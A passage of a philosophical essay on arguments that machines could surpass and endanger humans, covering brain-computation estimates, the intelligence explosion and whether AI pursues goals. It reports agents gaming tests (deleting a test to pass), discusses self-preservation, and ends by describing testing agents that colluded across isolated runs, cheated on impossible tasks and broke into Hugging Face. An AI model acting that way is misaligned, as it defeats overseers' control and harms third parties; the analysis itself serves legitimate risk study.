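How much the difference in energy matters depends partly on how much computing the brain does with the energy it uses. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but its computing power is much less certain. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith estimated it partly by counting signals. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions between neurons. If each passes on a signal between once every ten seconds and once a second, the total is 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second. If imitating each signal's effect takes 1 to 100 arithmetical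 operations, the brain does the equivalent of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second.

Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ floating-point operations per second would be enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software, and unlikely that it would take more than 10²¹. That upper figure is a hundred million times the bottom of his range, 10¹³.

For comparison, Nvidia's B200, a recent AI chip, can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision often used for training, and draws about 1,000 watts. In a data centre, networking, cooling and other equipment roughly double the power needed per chip. The largest AI data centres now draw about a gigawatt, enough to run around 500,000 such chips. The figures in this table are rounded and assume the chips work at full speed.

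| Operations a second needed to match a brain | B200 chips | Power | Multiple of the brain's 20 watts | Brains matched by one gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 1/200 | 10 watts | half | 100 million |
| 10¹⁵ | 1/2 | 1 kilowatt | 50 | 1 million |
| 10¹⁷ | 50 | 100 kilowatts | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| 10²¹ | 500,000 | 1 gigawatt | 50 million | 1 |

On Carlsmith's middle estimate, the brain is about fifty times as efficient as computer chips, but a machine with the same raw computing power would use no more electricity than a small heater. Even if matching the brain took 10²¹ operations a second, a single data centre could supply them. Efficiency matters less to companies that can buy electricity than it did to animals that had to find their own food.

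Thagard reports a much less favourable estimate, by Chris Eliasmith and Terrence Stewart, that an artificial neural network the size of a human brain would need half a gigawatt on ordinary computers. That is about 500,000 times the power in the second row of the table. Estimates this far apart can't all be measuring the same thing. A simulation that models neurons in detail needs far more computation than a machine that only has to match the brain's performance.

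The comparison doesn't show that any data centre is as intelligent as a human mind, because a chip running the wrong program could do 10¹⁵ arithmetical operations a second forever without thinking. Real programs also spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. And the table covers only what it takes to run a trained machine. It leaves out training, just as a brain's 20 watts leaves out evolution and childhood. So the figures make it unlikely that a shortage of raw computation or electricity will stop machines from matching us, but they don't show whether anyone can find the right program.

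### Kelly on cost and wet tissue

Kevin Kelly, a founder of *Wired* magazine, thinks cost will limit how closely machines can think like us. In *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017), he responds to Sam Harris and others who expect superhuman AI, who he believes rely on a misreading of the Church-Turing thesis, the idea that every general-purpose computer can carry out the same computations. That equivalence holds only with unlimited time and memory. A real machine has to think fast enough to be useful, and what it can do in real time depends on what it is made of.

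Kelly concludes that only very brain-like tissue would produce very human-like thought. Such tissue would be expensive, and the closer engineers came to a real brain, the more sense it would make to have a baby instead, since that takes nine months.

The joke leaves out the twenty years it takes for the baby to become an engineer, but the point about real time is correct. A computer that needed a century to work out where to step could not avoid the bus. But this implies that silicon minds will be unlike ours, as Kelly himself says. He expects AI to resemble aeroplanes, which fly without flapping their wings, and he considers the strangeness of its thinking its main advantage.

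That should not reassure anyone worried about extinction. A machine that solves problems we can't, in ways we don't recognise, is closer to what defenders of the short argument fear than a copy of a human would be. Kelly also doubts that any single machine will exceed people at everything, but this is a separate objection about whether intelligence has one scale, and it does not depend on cost. Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply to his essay, finds his arguments unconvincing and calls it almost certain that machines will surpass us eventually.

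Cost could still delay the machines or keep them scarce. At ten US cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity would cost ten cents an hour for the machine in the table's second row, ten dollars for the third, and $100,000 for the fourth. Few employers would pay $100,000 an hour to replace a worker who costs $50 an hour. The chips cost even more than the electricity. If the true figure is near the top of the range, superhuman machines might be possible but very rare. Even a few could be enough to cause a catastrophe, though, if they were far more capable than people.

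### Does intelligence need a body?

Kelly also argues that we think with our whole bodies. The gut has its own nervous system, which influences decisions that seem purely rational. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had argued since the 1960s that intelligence rests on bodily know-how that nobody can fully write down as rules, such as how to move around a room.

A body might be necessary because creatures learn through their bodies. A child finds out what "heavy" means by lifting things, and a program that has only read the word may have missed part of its meaning. This is plausible, and it would explain why some practical tasks are so hard for machines. But people have written down much of what they learned with their bodies, and developers can give a machine cameras, arms and a simulated world to practise in. If bodies are necessary, the short argument would apply only to robots, which many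 companies are building.

Stephen Hawking did physics for decades while he could hardly move, which is good evidence that someone can go on thinking without much use of their body. People often cite cases of severe paralysis as proof that thinking doesn't need a body, but Hawking's case is much weaker evidence that someone could learn to think without one, because he grew up able to walk and handle things.

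A stricter version of the objection is that intelligence needs a living body, with hunger and hormones. Thagard, more cautiously, thinks computers are unlikely ever to reproduce how human bodies use energy, so AI will have to duplicate or work around what imagery, emotion and conscious experience contribute to human thought. But working around an emotion would not require a machine to feel it. A machine could keep away from a cliff, as a frightened person does, because it had calculated the harm a fall would do.

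### The same work in another way

The online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives a general reply to objections like these in *Isn't there something special about humans that mere machines could never emulate?* It says that such a special quality is unlikely and doesn't matter much anyway. Even if some part of biological reasoning were very hard to put into a machine, AI could do the same kind of work differently, just as Deep Blue found winning chess moves in a very different way from Garry Kasparov. On this view, what matters is whether machines can predict and steer the world.

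The reply is strong against any objection that is really about copying the brain, because an obstacle to copying a brain need not be an obstacle to a different design. It answers Thagard's objection that the chips wouldn't fit in the skull, Kelly's objection about expensive wet tissue, and the half of Landgrebe and Smith's argument that concerns modelling the nervous system. It also answers the objection based on the theorem about Dr. Ingenia, as long as the theorem is only about human-like behaviour.

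But "need not be" is a weaker claim than "is not". Chess is weak support for the general case, because it is the kind of confined, rule-governed setting in which Smith already granted that machines win. Deep Blue could replace Kasparov's judgement with a search through some 200 million positions a second because the rules of chess fix the result of every move. Nobody has such rules for running a laboratory or winning a war. The reply therefore needs evidence from machines that do well in open settings, which If Anyone Builds It leaves to later chapters on how developers train AI.

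Three of the objections apply to every design, so a different design doesn't answer them. The argument from Gödel's theorem applies to any ordinary computer, but it fails for other reasons. Landgrebe and Smith's claim about the environment would also apply to any machine, though it seems to count equally against people. The third is the conjecture that learning broad competence, human-like or not, from data takes more examples or computation than anyone will ever have. No one has proved it, and Guerzhoy explains why a proof would be so difficult. It also remains open for machines that outdo people at nearly everything, and disproving it may require building one.

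## From human-level to superhuman machines

A perfect silicon copy of a brain would be exactly as clever as the brain. So even if chips can do whatever neurons do, that alone is no reason to expect machines that out-think people, which step 2 of the short argument requires. The argument's defenders give two reasons to expect them. The first is that digital machines have advantages that brains lack. The second is that people who can build a machine as clever as themselves can go on to build a cleverer one, and the machines can then take over the work of building even cleverer ones.

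### Copies that share what they learn

A trained neural network consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and any suitable computer that loads the same weights will behave the same way. If a fire destroys one computer, engineers can load the weights onto another. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Hinton calls such a model immortal.

A person's knowledge depends on the particular cells and connections in her brain, and it is lost when they die. Hinton thinks engineers could build machines like this too, using low-power analogue circuits that exploit the quirks of each chip. He calls their computation mortal. To preserve an old machine's knowledge, engineers would have to train a new one to imitate its answers. This is roughly how schools work, and Hinton describes education as "a slow and painful process".

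Digital copies have a much faster method:

1. Engineers load the same model onto thousands of machines.
2. Each copy trains on different data, which produces a set of changes to its weights.
3. The machines average these changes.
4. Every copy applies the average, so the copies are identical again and each has gained from all the data.

This works because a given weight does the same job in every copy, so a useful change in one is useful in the rest. Connections in different people's brains don't correspond in this way. Even if a surgeon could copy the strength of every connection in a French speaker's brain into an English speaker's, the English speaker would be very unlikely to end up speaking French.

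Hinton says this sharing is why chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person. He concludes that large-scale digital computation is probably far better than biology at acquiring knowledge, and may soon be much more intelligent than we are. He agrees with Anil Seth that brains do not separate software from hardware, but he considers this a handicap, whereas Seth had treated it as a reason to doubt that chips could be conscious.

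On Hinton's view, machines have an advantage over brains, but it comes from digital rather than analogue computing and has little to do with carbon. An analogue silicon computer would lose what it had learned when its hardware failed, as a brain does when it dies, while living tissue that somehow computed digitally could share what it learned. Hinton can therefore accept the substrate premise and still deny that brains and computers are equals.

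### Whether machines learn better than brains

Hinton also argues that backpropagation, the procedure that developers use to train neural networks, scales much better than any procedure yet found for analogue hardware. Backpropagation traces an error in the output back through the network to find how much each weight contributed to it, so that every weight can change in the direction that reduces the error.

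Backpropagation has been compared with other learning procedures that engineers have found, but not with the brain's, because nobody knows exactly how the brain learns. The comparison therefore can't show that backpropagation is better than the brain's method. The amount that chatbots learn doesn't show this either, because a child learns to talk after hearing a tiny fraction of the words in a chatbot's training data, which suggests that the child gets more out of each sentence.

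The case for superhuman machines can still hold without a better learning rule, though. A thousand mediocre students who could merge their memories every evening would soon know more than one brilliant student who couldn't. Merging helps only while the students study different things, but there are plenty of different things to study.

The step from knowing more to being more intelligent is harder. A library contains more knowledge than any reader but produces no ideas. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Hinton thinks language models could become hugely smarter by training on inconsistencies among their own beliefs. If a model reasons from some of its beliefs to a conclusion that contradicts another, the inconsistency can serve as a training signal, which requires no new data. Hinton said that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, agrees.

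The idea is promising, but a contradiction shows only that at least one belief is false, so a model could restore consistency by dropping a true one. A program can check a mathematical proof, but resolving two conflicting beliefs about a drug may require a clinical trial. The method should therefore work best in subjects where a machine can check its own answers. This fits Hinton's boldest prediction for the next ten years, which is about mathematicians.

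### From AI to AI+

Chalmers took the other way of closing the gap. His argument needs three labels. "AI" is a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" is one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument runs:

1. There will be AI.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+.
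3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++.

The conclusion is that there will be AI++. As in his other arguments, each line holds only if there are no defeaters. He allowed decades for each of the last two steps. He supported the first premise with the arguments from emulating brains and from evolution. Step 2 of the short argument depends on both the first and second premises, but it could be true even if the third is false.

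The second premise depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Human reproduction, the usual way of making a human-level intelligence, is not obviously extendible, since, as he points out, getting better at sex doesn't produce more intelligent babies. Machine learning looks much more promising, because developers who had trained a machine as intelligent as a person could improve the learning algorithm and train it further.

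Brain emulation, like having babies, is not a method that can be extended to produce greater-than-human intelligence, because improving it only makes the copy of a brain more faithful. In his later reply to critics, Chalmers said that the case for human-level AI should rest mainly on emulation, with evolution secondary. His preferred support for the first premise therefore gives the least support to the second. He had already anticipated this problem and suggested that emulated brains, running on fast hardware or in large groups, would help researchers find another method that they could extend.

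The definitions also leave a small gap. An improved method gives a machine more intelligent than the last one, but if the last one matched an average person, the new one might only match a good lawyer, while AI+ has to be more intelligent than every human. The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that no method can be extended without limit. According to *Introduction* (Awret 2012), which opened a journal symposium on Chalmers's paper, he added that breakthroughs in hardware are unpredictable. Chalmers replied that a small, finite extension is enough for this step. That is right if the distance from an average person to a genius is small compared with the improvement the method can still produce.

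Human intelligence could already be at or near the maximum, as Kelly suggests, but that would be a strange coincidence. Human brains stopped evolving to be bigger when extra size no longer led to more surviving children, and there is no reason why that point should also be the limit of what physics allows.

### The explosion, and reasons it might fizzle

The statistician I. J. Good gave the argument for the third premise in 1965. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed us at every intellectual activity could design better machines than we can. Those machines could design even better ones, and Good thought this would lead to an "intelligence explosion".

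Chalmers made the reasoning exact. If every machine can build a successor that exceeds it in intelligence by at least as much as the first AI+ exceeded its builder, a long enough series of machines will reach superintelligence. The crucial assumption, which he calls the proportionality thesis, is that a gain in intelligence always makes a system proportionately better at designing intelligent systems.

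If each generation of machines is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, the forty-ninth will be more than 100 times as intelligent as the original designers. But the gains might shrink, a possibility Chalmers himself mentioned. If they fell from 10 per cent to 5, then to 2.5 and so on, the machines could go on building successors forever and never be more than about 21 per cent more intelligent than the original designers.

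Chalmers doubted that the gains would shrink, because even among humans small differences in design ability seem to have large results. He noted that Alan Turing helped to invent the computer, while an average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replies that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries had not yet been made. Thorstad also argues that Chalmers confuses intelligence with design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but couldn't have done his work. Turing's achievements are a good reason to think that his design ability was far above average, not slightly above it.

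All of this seems correct, and it leaves the proportionality thesis with little support. Thorstad also gives reasons to expect growth to slow. One is that good ideas become harder to find once the easy ones have been found. In the 1950s American regulators approved over forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s the figure was less than one. Computer chips followed the same pattern. From 1971 to 2014 the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but the productivity of the research behind it fell to an eighteenth of its starting level.

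The chip example supports both sides. Ideas got harder to find, but progress continued at the same pace because companies put in vastly more people and money. Thorstad says this couldn't last. He is surely right about human researchers, since each takes decades to raise and train. But if the researchers are programs, anyone with enough chips can copy them.

Nick Bostrom's formula for the rate of progress, which Thorstad quotes and criticises, divides the effort that goes into improving machines by the difficulty of improving them. Suppose the next doubling of ability is twice as hard as the last. If the improved machines supply three times the effort, that doubling will take two-thirds as long as the last, and progress speeds up. If they supply only one and a half times the effort, it will take a third longer, and progress slows down. Thorstad establishes that the difficulty rises, but the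 dispute is about whether effort would rise faster, which examples from pharmacy don't show.

Bottlenecks could also slow progress. If engineers can't speed up the part of a program that takes a tenth of its running time, the whole program can never run more than ten times as fast, however much they speed up the rest. Kelly makes a similar point about science in general, and mocks as "thinkism" the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds progress back. Cells take days or years to respond to an experiment, however clever the biologist is. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about particles without a collider. AI research is less exposed to this problem than biology because most of its experiments run on computers. But that also means it would need more and more chips, and Thorstad notes that mines, factories and power stations take time to build.

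His least convincing point is his claim that in chess and Go, exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in skill, as measured by Elo ratings. The Elo scale is logarithmic. A lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one, and a lead of 800 means about a hundred to one, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Chalmers had warned that an argument can succeed on one measure of intelligence and fail on a rescaled version of it, and his warning also applies to arguments against an intelligence explosion.

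### How much growth the short argument needs

Thorstad disputes the very strong claim that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He calculates that intelligence would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold even if it doubled every two years, and almost 350 years if it grew by 2 per cent a year. In Bostrom's model, intelligence doubles in seven and a half months and approaches infinity as it nears eighteen months.

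Thorstad uses world population to show how such projections can go wrong. It rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a 1960 model implied that it would become infinite by 2026. The United Nations now expects it to level off at around 11 billion.

The example does show that growth can slow. But if that projection is right, population will level off far above where it started, and machine intelligence might do the same. Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that machines may come close to human intelligence, and says that diminishing returns may not be a severe threat to research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond what we know. Step 2 of the short argument may require no more than that. A million copies of a machine somewhat better than the best human scientists would satisfy it without an intelligence explosion.

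If Thorstad is right, the capability step still holds, but not in its most dramatic form. People would have more time to notice and correct mistakes, and the machines they faced would have an advantage over them but not almost unlimited power. Both differences would greatly affect who would win a conflict.

### Prinz and the simulated world

The philosopher Prinz, in *Singularity and Inevitable Doom*, objects that Chalmers's argument proves both too much and too little. As Chalmers reports it, Prinz starts from another of Bostrom's arguments. Superintelligent beings could simulate whole worlds with minds in them. If such beings are likely to arise, simulated minds probably far outnumber ordinary ones, and we are probably among the simulated. So the explosion has already happened, somewhere outside our world. And our creators would probably destroy us before we built anything that could threaten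 them, so we will never reach AI++.

Chalmers has some sympathy with the premise about simulations but not with the conclusion that ours would be shut down. He expects that superintelligent beings would run millions of simulated universes at once, as scientists leave a program running overnight, and look only at the statistics. Unwatched worlds would pose little danger to their makers, so there would be no need to switch them off. He adds that destruction from outside would count as a defeater, which is consistent with his conclusion because he claims only that AI++ will come absent defeaters.

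The objection matters little to the short argument. It assumes that superintelligence is possible, and even that it exists, so it can't be a reason to think that machines are unable to surpass us. At most, it is a reason to think that something else will kill us first.

### More than one kind of intelligence

Everything so far has treated intelligence as a single quantity, like height, which Kelly thinks is the basic mistake. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence. A squirrel remembers where it has put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is much less capable in most other ways. Kelly sees a mind as a bundle of abilities, each with its own scale, so he thinks "smarter than humans" doesn't mean anything. Engineers also face trade-offs, so a machine built to do everything will do each thing worse than a specialized one. He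 says that after two hundred years of industry, no single machine can beat an average person at every physical task.

*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* takes a similar view of present systems and rejects the idea that AI climbs from narrow abilities to the human level and then beyond it. It argues that AI is likely to be superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others, and to combine insight with errors that few people would make, sometimes within a single subject.

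Chalmers had prepared for this objection by restating his argument without the word "intelligence". The restated argument needs an ability, perhaps programming, that lets systems with more of it build systems with even more. Increases in that ability must also increase another that we care about, such as doing science or making weapons. If programming ability explodes, the second ability will then rise with it, and the argument doesn't require ranking different animals by intelligence. The two abilities tend to go together in people, but whether they do in machines is an empirical question, and Chalmers admits that the answer isn't trivial.

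Kelly's trade-offs are real, but they apply to designs with fixed resources. A person has one brain and one lifetime, so she can't become both a concert pianist and a surgeon without giving something up, whereas a company building AI can add more chips or combine several specialised programs. Kelly's point that no one machine outdoes a human body at everything is also less reassuring than it seems, because an army with trucks, cranes and aircraft would easily defeat an army without them.

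His objection does undermine the term "human-level". If machines' abilities are as uneven as he and *Strange Intelligence* suppose, a machine may never match a person in every ability at once, because its best abilities may be far beyond ours by the time its worst reaches our level. Anyone who waits for a machine to equal humans generally before worrying could wait too long, and Chalmers's step from AI to AI+ might have no clear beginning.

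### When it might happen

Forecasters have disagreed for sixty years, partly because they were forecasting different things. The older dates in the table come from Chalmers, and Thorstad reports the two surveys.

| Forecaster | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| I. J. Good, 1965 | a machine far beyond any human | by 2000 |
| Vernor Vinge, 1993 | greater-than-human intelligence | between 2005 and 2030 |
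| Eliezer Yudkowsky, 1996 | an intelligence explosion | by 2021 |
| Ray Kurzweil, 2005 | human-level AI | by 2030 |
| Chalmers, 2010 | human-level AI | more likely than not before 2100 |
| Researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues, 2016 | human-level AI | even chance within 40 years |
| Researchers surveyed by Müller and Bostrom, 2016 | human-level AI | even chance by 2050, 90 per cent by 2070 |
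| Hinton, 2026 | AI better than the best mathematicians | within ten years |

Good's and Yudkowsky's estimates were both wrong. Yudkowsky had based his on hardware trends and later disowned it. Chalmers thought the real obstacle was software and that nobody was close to finding the right algorithms. He would have been surprised to see human-level AI before 2040.

The survey figures also deserve some caution, because Thorstad notes that the answers Grace and colleagues received depended on how they asked the question. Hinton's forecast is narrower than the rest, since a program could beat every mathematician and still be unable to run a business. Fortune reports that he also expects AI to match Albert Einstein, though perhaps in the next twenty years rather than the next few.

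Past forecasts that were too early are a reason to distrust the next predicted date, but they are weak evidence that the event will never happen, because a forecaster who gets the year wrong may still be right about where the technology is heading.

### What working machines prove about silicon

In 2016 Sam Harris had to point to the brain to show that matter can think. A machine that plays chess, writes a working program or solves a competition problem in mathematics is more direct proof that silicon can do that task, and the proof does not depend on a theory of multiple realisation.

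Some writers believe the proof already covers intelligence in general. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophers' news site Daily Nous, discusses a published case for counting present-day language models as generally intelligent. To the objection that such models don't act on their own, its proponents reply that intelligence doesn't require autonomy, and they compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked. The post's writer thinks they pass over a serious dispute too quickly and would want much more argument from a student.

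If the paper is right, the half of step 1 that concerns thinking is no longer a philosophical question, because readers can check it by using a chatbot. Even if its critic is right that the models lack agency, no one has shown that agency requires carbon. A chess program already pursues a goal in the weak sense that step 1 requires.

The arguments about octopuses and replacement neurons therefore matter only for tasks that machines can't do yet. A reader may accept every success so far and still hold that some remaining ability, perhaps judgement in an unfamiliar crisis, depends on living tissue. No list of successes can refute that view, but the general arguments count against it, since they give a reason to expect that some other material could do whatever brains do. Each new success also makes the view harder to hold, because it leaves fewer abilities that might need a brain.

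## Whether machines would pursue goals

Step 3 of the short argument is that some machines will pursue goals in the world. Knowledge alone is not enough for this, since a machine could know more science than anyone alive and still do nothing until somebody asked it a question. Critics often reply that computers don't want anything, but whether this is true depends on what "want" means.

### What "wanting" has to mean

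Suppose a company asks a coding agent, a language model that can edit files and run software, to make a broken program pass its tests. A person who says the agent "wants" the tests to pass might mean that it has a felt desire, and is pleased when they pass and frustrated when they don't. She might mean that it has a represented goal, so that something inside it stands for passing the tests and the agent compares possible actions against that. Or she might be describing only its behaviour: the agent makes a change, runs the tests, reads the error message and tries something else.

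Anyone can check the claim about behaviour by putting an obstacle in the agent's way and seeing whether it reaches the same outcome by another route. A thermostat barely passes, because it can only keep the heating on for longer, which can help if someone opens a window but not if the boiler breaks. A coding agent whose code fails a test can install a missing component, rewrite a function or delete the test, although deleting the test doesn't fix the code.

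The short argument depends only on this steering behaviour, for the same reason that it doesn't depend on machines being conscious. A represented goal matters mainly as evidence that a system will behave this way, since a system that compares actions with an outcome is more likely to get past an obstacle it never met in training.

Rob Bensinger's definition of a goal in *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* is about as thin as it could be. Besides consciousness, self-knowledge and stability over time, he says that goal pursuit does not require:

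- a separate part of the system that holds the goal
- a single goal, or parts that all work towards the same one
- a goal about the physical world instead of the system's own mind
- physical actions, since the output may be text, or information that programmers extract from inside the system
- the absence of people from the process.

The last item is included because a person who carries out a machine's instructions may not understand what they will result in, so her involvement may not protect anyone.

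These requirements are so weak that coding agents already meet them, so it is hard to deny that machines pursue goals. But the weak requirements also make the claim less alarming than it sounds. The serious disagreement is about how hard machines will pursue an outcome, for how long, and over how much of the world.

### Demand and training

Companies build agents because customers will pay for them. Grace points out that a system without goals might do almost the same intellectual work, but a person would have to work out from the objective what needed doing and ask the system each question. An agent does the person's part too. The faster machines become, the more time companies lose by waiting for the person.

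Training also favours goal pursuit. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and a program scores the attempts. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make the behaviour in successful attempts more likely. Nobody has to specify how to succeed. The procedure strengthens any habit that helps, and on long tasks it nearly always helps to retry after a failure or look for a way round an obstacle.

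In *Models Are Designed to Persist, Reason, and Coordinate*, Breunig (2026) criticizes news reports about AI hacking for exaggerating the models' agency and obscuring the role of the people who train them. AI companies deliberately give models the abilities that make them good hackers. The criticism is fair, but it supports step 3, because the argument doesn't need goals to appear by accident if companies design their models to be persistent.

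Bensinger thinks machines would develop goals even if nobody intended them to. Natural selection favored ancestors of ours who solved local problems, such as avoiding poisonous berries, and the result was a brain that pursues goals and can also do astrophysics. He adds that advanced science requires strict control over which thoughts to follow up. He argues that it will be hard to keep a system that is strategic about what happens inside its own mind from also being strategic about what happens outside it.

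Evolution is only one case, and strategic thinking doesn't always extend from one domain to others. A chess program concentrates its search on the most promising moves, but it never considers ways to win other than by legal moves on the board. Bensinger's point is stronger for a machine that orders chemicals and runs a laboratory, because its plans already include the outside world.

### Coherence arguments

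A more abstract argument starts from inconsistent preferences. An agent might prefer apples to bananas, bananas to pears, and pears to apples, and be willing to pay a penny to swap any fruit for one it prefers. If it starts with an apple, it will pay a penny to swap the apple for a pear, another to swap the pear for a banana, and a third to swap the banana for an apple. It then has an apple again but three pence less, and a trader could repeat this until the agent had no money left.

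In the 1940s John von Neumann, the mathematician at the top of Sam Harris's scale, and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved a theorem about agents that avoid such cycles and meet a few other conditions. These agents choose as if they were maximising expected utility. The expected utility of an action *a* is

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

where U(*o*) is the score of outcome *o*, P(*o* | *a*) is its probability if the agent does *a*, and the sum runs over all the outcomes. If one plan has a 90 per cent chance of an outcome worth 10, and another has a 50 per cent chance of an outcome worth 16, with nothing otherwise, the agent picks the first, because 9 is more than 8.

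Coherence arguments use results like this to predict what machines will become. Bensinger argues that departures from the pattern usually waste resources, so developers, training procedures and machines that can modify themselves will tend to remove them. He expects machines to behave more like maximisers over time as a result.

The prediction is much less secure than the theorem. Consistency doesn't imply that an agent is trying to change anything. A machine that only hums is a perfect maximiser of a utility function that ranks humming highest. Consistency leads to goals in the world only if the machine's utility function is about the world. The pressure towards consistency may also be weak, since an agent with circular preferences about fruit loses money only if someone offers it trades that exploit them.

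Grace adds that a machine's attempts to repair itself might fail. Her example is an agent that prefers apples to bananas, ranks bananas and oranges equally, and prefers oranges to pears, but also prefers pears to apples. It notices that it sometimes treats oranges as better than pears and sometimes as worse, so it lowers oranges to the level of pears. Its preferences are still circular, because it now prefers apples to bananas, bananas to pears, and pears to apples. She guesses that failed repairs like this are rarer than successful ones, but she doesn't know.

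The philosopher Adam Bales has questioned whether expected utility is the right model. Thorstad cites him when noting that many arguments about power-seeking simply assume that artificial agents are well described as having goals and optimising them. The doubt is reasonable for language models in particular. If a language model planned cautiously under one wording of a request and recklessly under another, no single utility function over the results would predict both.

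### Goal-directed, but not a maximiser

Grace objects that even if machines do pursue goals, "goal-directed" may not mean the same thing throughout the argument. Utility maximisation is the kind of goal-directedness that makes most goals dangerous, because a maximiser takes every effective opportunity to get what it scores highly. Economic demand and training may produce a milder kind.

Grace describes a range of systems that all keep a room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit. An ordinary thermostat is at one end, and a thermostat that also controls the windows is further along. The system at the far end rebuilds the house, pays for research and builds a mining empire to hold that temperature. No physical system can be a perfect maximiser, because the calculations would be too large, so all real systems fall short of the far end. Grace calls these real systems "pseudo-agents" and includes humans among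 them.

A weak pseudo-agent might be a robot built from a huge number of reflexes, such as "if in the hallway, move north". It could tidy a house reliably, but it wouldn't look for strange new ways to do so or tend to make itself more consistent.

Customers might well prefer machines of this sort. Employers often choose staff who follow the rules over staff who advance the company's interests in unexpected ways. If strong maximisers are as destructive as people fear, they should also cause smaller problems for their owners, which would give the owners a reason to buy something less extreme. Grace imagines an AI that makes Walmart profitable by planning and forecasting as a good manager would, without considering whether to manipulate everybody's brains.

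This is a strong objection to inferring that any agent must be a maximiser, but it does not refute step 3, which requires only that some machines pursue goals. Grace says that nobody has measured how much goal-directedness a disaster would take, or how strong the forces are that push machines towards that level. She also concedes that humans, who are not very far along the range, are already enough like maximisers to be alarming.

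### Keeping the intelligence and leaving out the agency

People might avoid the problem altogether by building machines that think but don't act. The 2016 reply to Harris in Conscious Entities depends on the claim that agency is separate from speed and inventiveness. It also argued that there had been no progress on agency so far and that machines could only imitate it.

Readers of the post gave two answers. One was the usual reply to Searle, that a good enough imitation is just as dangerous. The other was that companies have an incentive to build risky machines. A company that wants a machine to design new products wants it to find solutions outside the usual limits, and a machine that can do that may also be able to get around the limits meant to control it. Cautious companies can refuse to build such machines, but less cautious competitors will then beat them.

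Agency is also easy to add to a model. A short program can prompt the model for the next step, carry it out, return the result to the model and repeat. Anyone with access to a capable model could do this.

The reply from incentives is enough to support step 3, which requires only that some developers build agents. But it depends on agents being profitable, and governments can change that. If a law made owners pay for any damage their agents caused, many companies might settle for machines that only answer questions.

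### Drives that evolution produced

A different objection is that people fear machines because they picture them as animals. Boudry (2025), in *The Selfish Machine*, says that the crucial thing to ask about a superhuman computer is whether it evolved by natural selection. Maarten Boudry, a philosopher, argues that natural selection is brutally competitive and tends to make creatures selfish. The objection runs roughly like this:

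1. Drives for self-preservation and dominance come from natural selection.
2. Machines have not gone through natural selection.
3. So machines will not have those drives.

The conclusion follows only if natural selection is the sole source of such drives. The second premise is also disputed. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety has argued that AI systems already undergo a form of natural selection, because companies keep and copy those that do best in the market.

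In *The Selfish Machine?*, the academic paper behind Boudry's essay, Boudry and Friederich reply that this doesn't establish much, because a process can be more or less Darwinian. In his talk *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, Boudry compared AI development to the domestication of animals. People bred dogs to be friendly and obedient, and developers can likewise select machines for helpfulness. The two philosophers do accept that superintelligent machines would be a grave danger if they went feral and reproduced without human supervision.

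Domestication is a better comparison for machine development than life in the wild, but it can also produce unwanted behavior. Breeders get the traits they select for, along with any others that come with them. A sheepdog bred for herding, for example, may also herd children. Similarly, developers who select machines for finishing difficult tasks should expect them to be persistent, even in situations where nobody wants that.

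Self-preservation could also arise without any drive for it, since a machine usually has to keep running to finish its task. Boudry doubts this reasoning, pointing out that a chess engine's only goal is checkmate, yet it doesn't resist being switched off just before its winning move. He thinks programmers can make every objective conditional, so that the machine pursues it only until further notice. But he takes seriously the danger that a language model might imitate self-preservation so well that nobody could tell the difference, since it learns from human writing and humans resist death.

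Step 3 can be true even if machines never fear death or enjoy power, and the evolutionary objection may be right that they won't. A coding agent pursues the goal of passing a test, although it did not evolve by natural selection. Boudry himself supports strict limits on agents that work for long periods without supervision.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 agents built by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest account of why. Two of the investigators work for METR, a non-profit that studies what AI models can do, and the third is chief scientist at Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 records of agents' work, including the reasoning the models wrote before acting.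 Their statements about what an agent believed or wanted rely largely on that written reasoning.

OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a set of hacking tests. Each agent was one run of a model on one task, and was supposed to be isolated from the others. An agent had to break into a particular program through a particular flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. The people who wrote the tests estimated that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs could not be broken into that way.

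Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some found a way to exchange messages. About 1,200 agents eventually joined in and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the right answer to any task.

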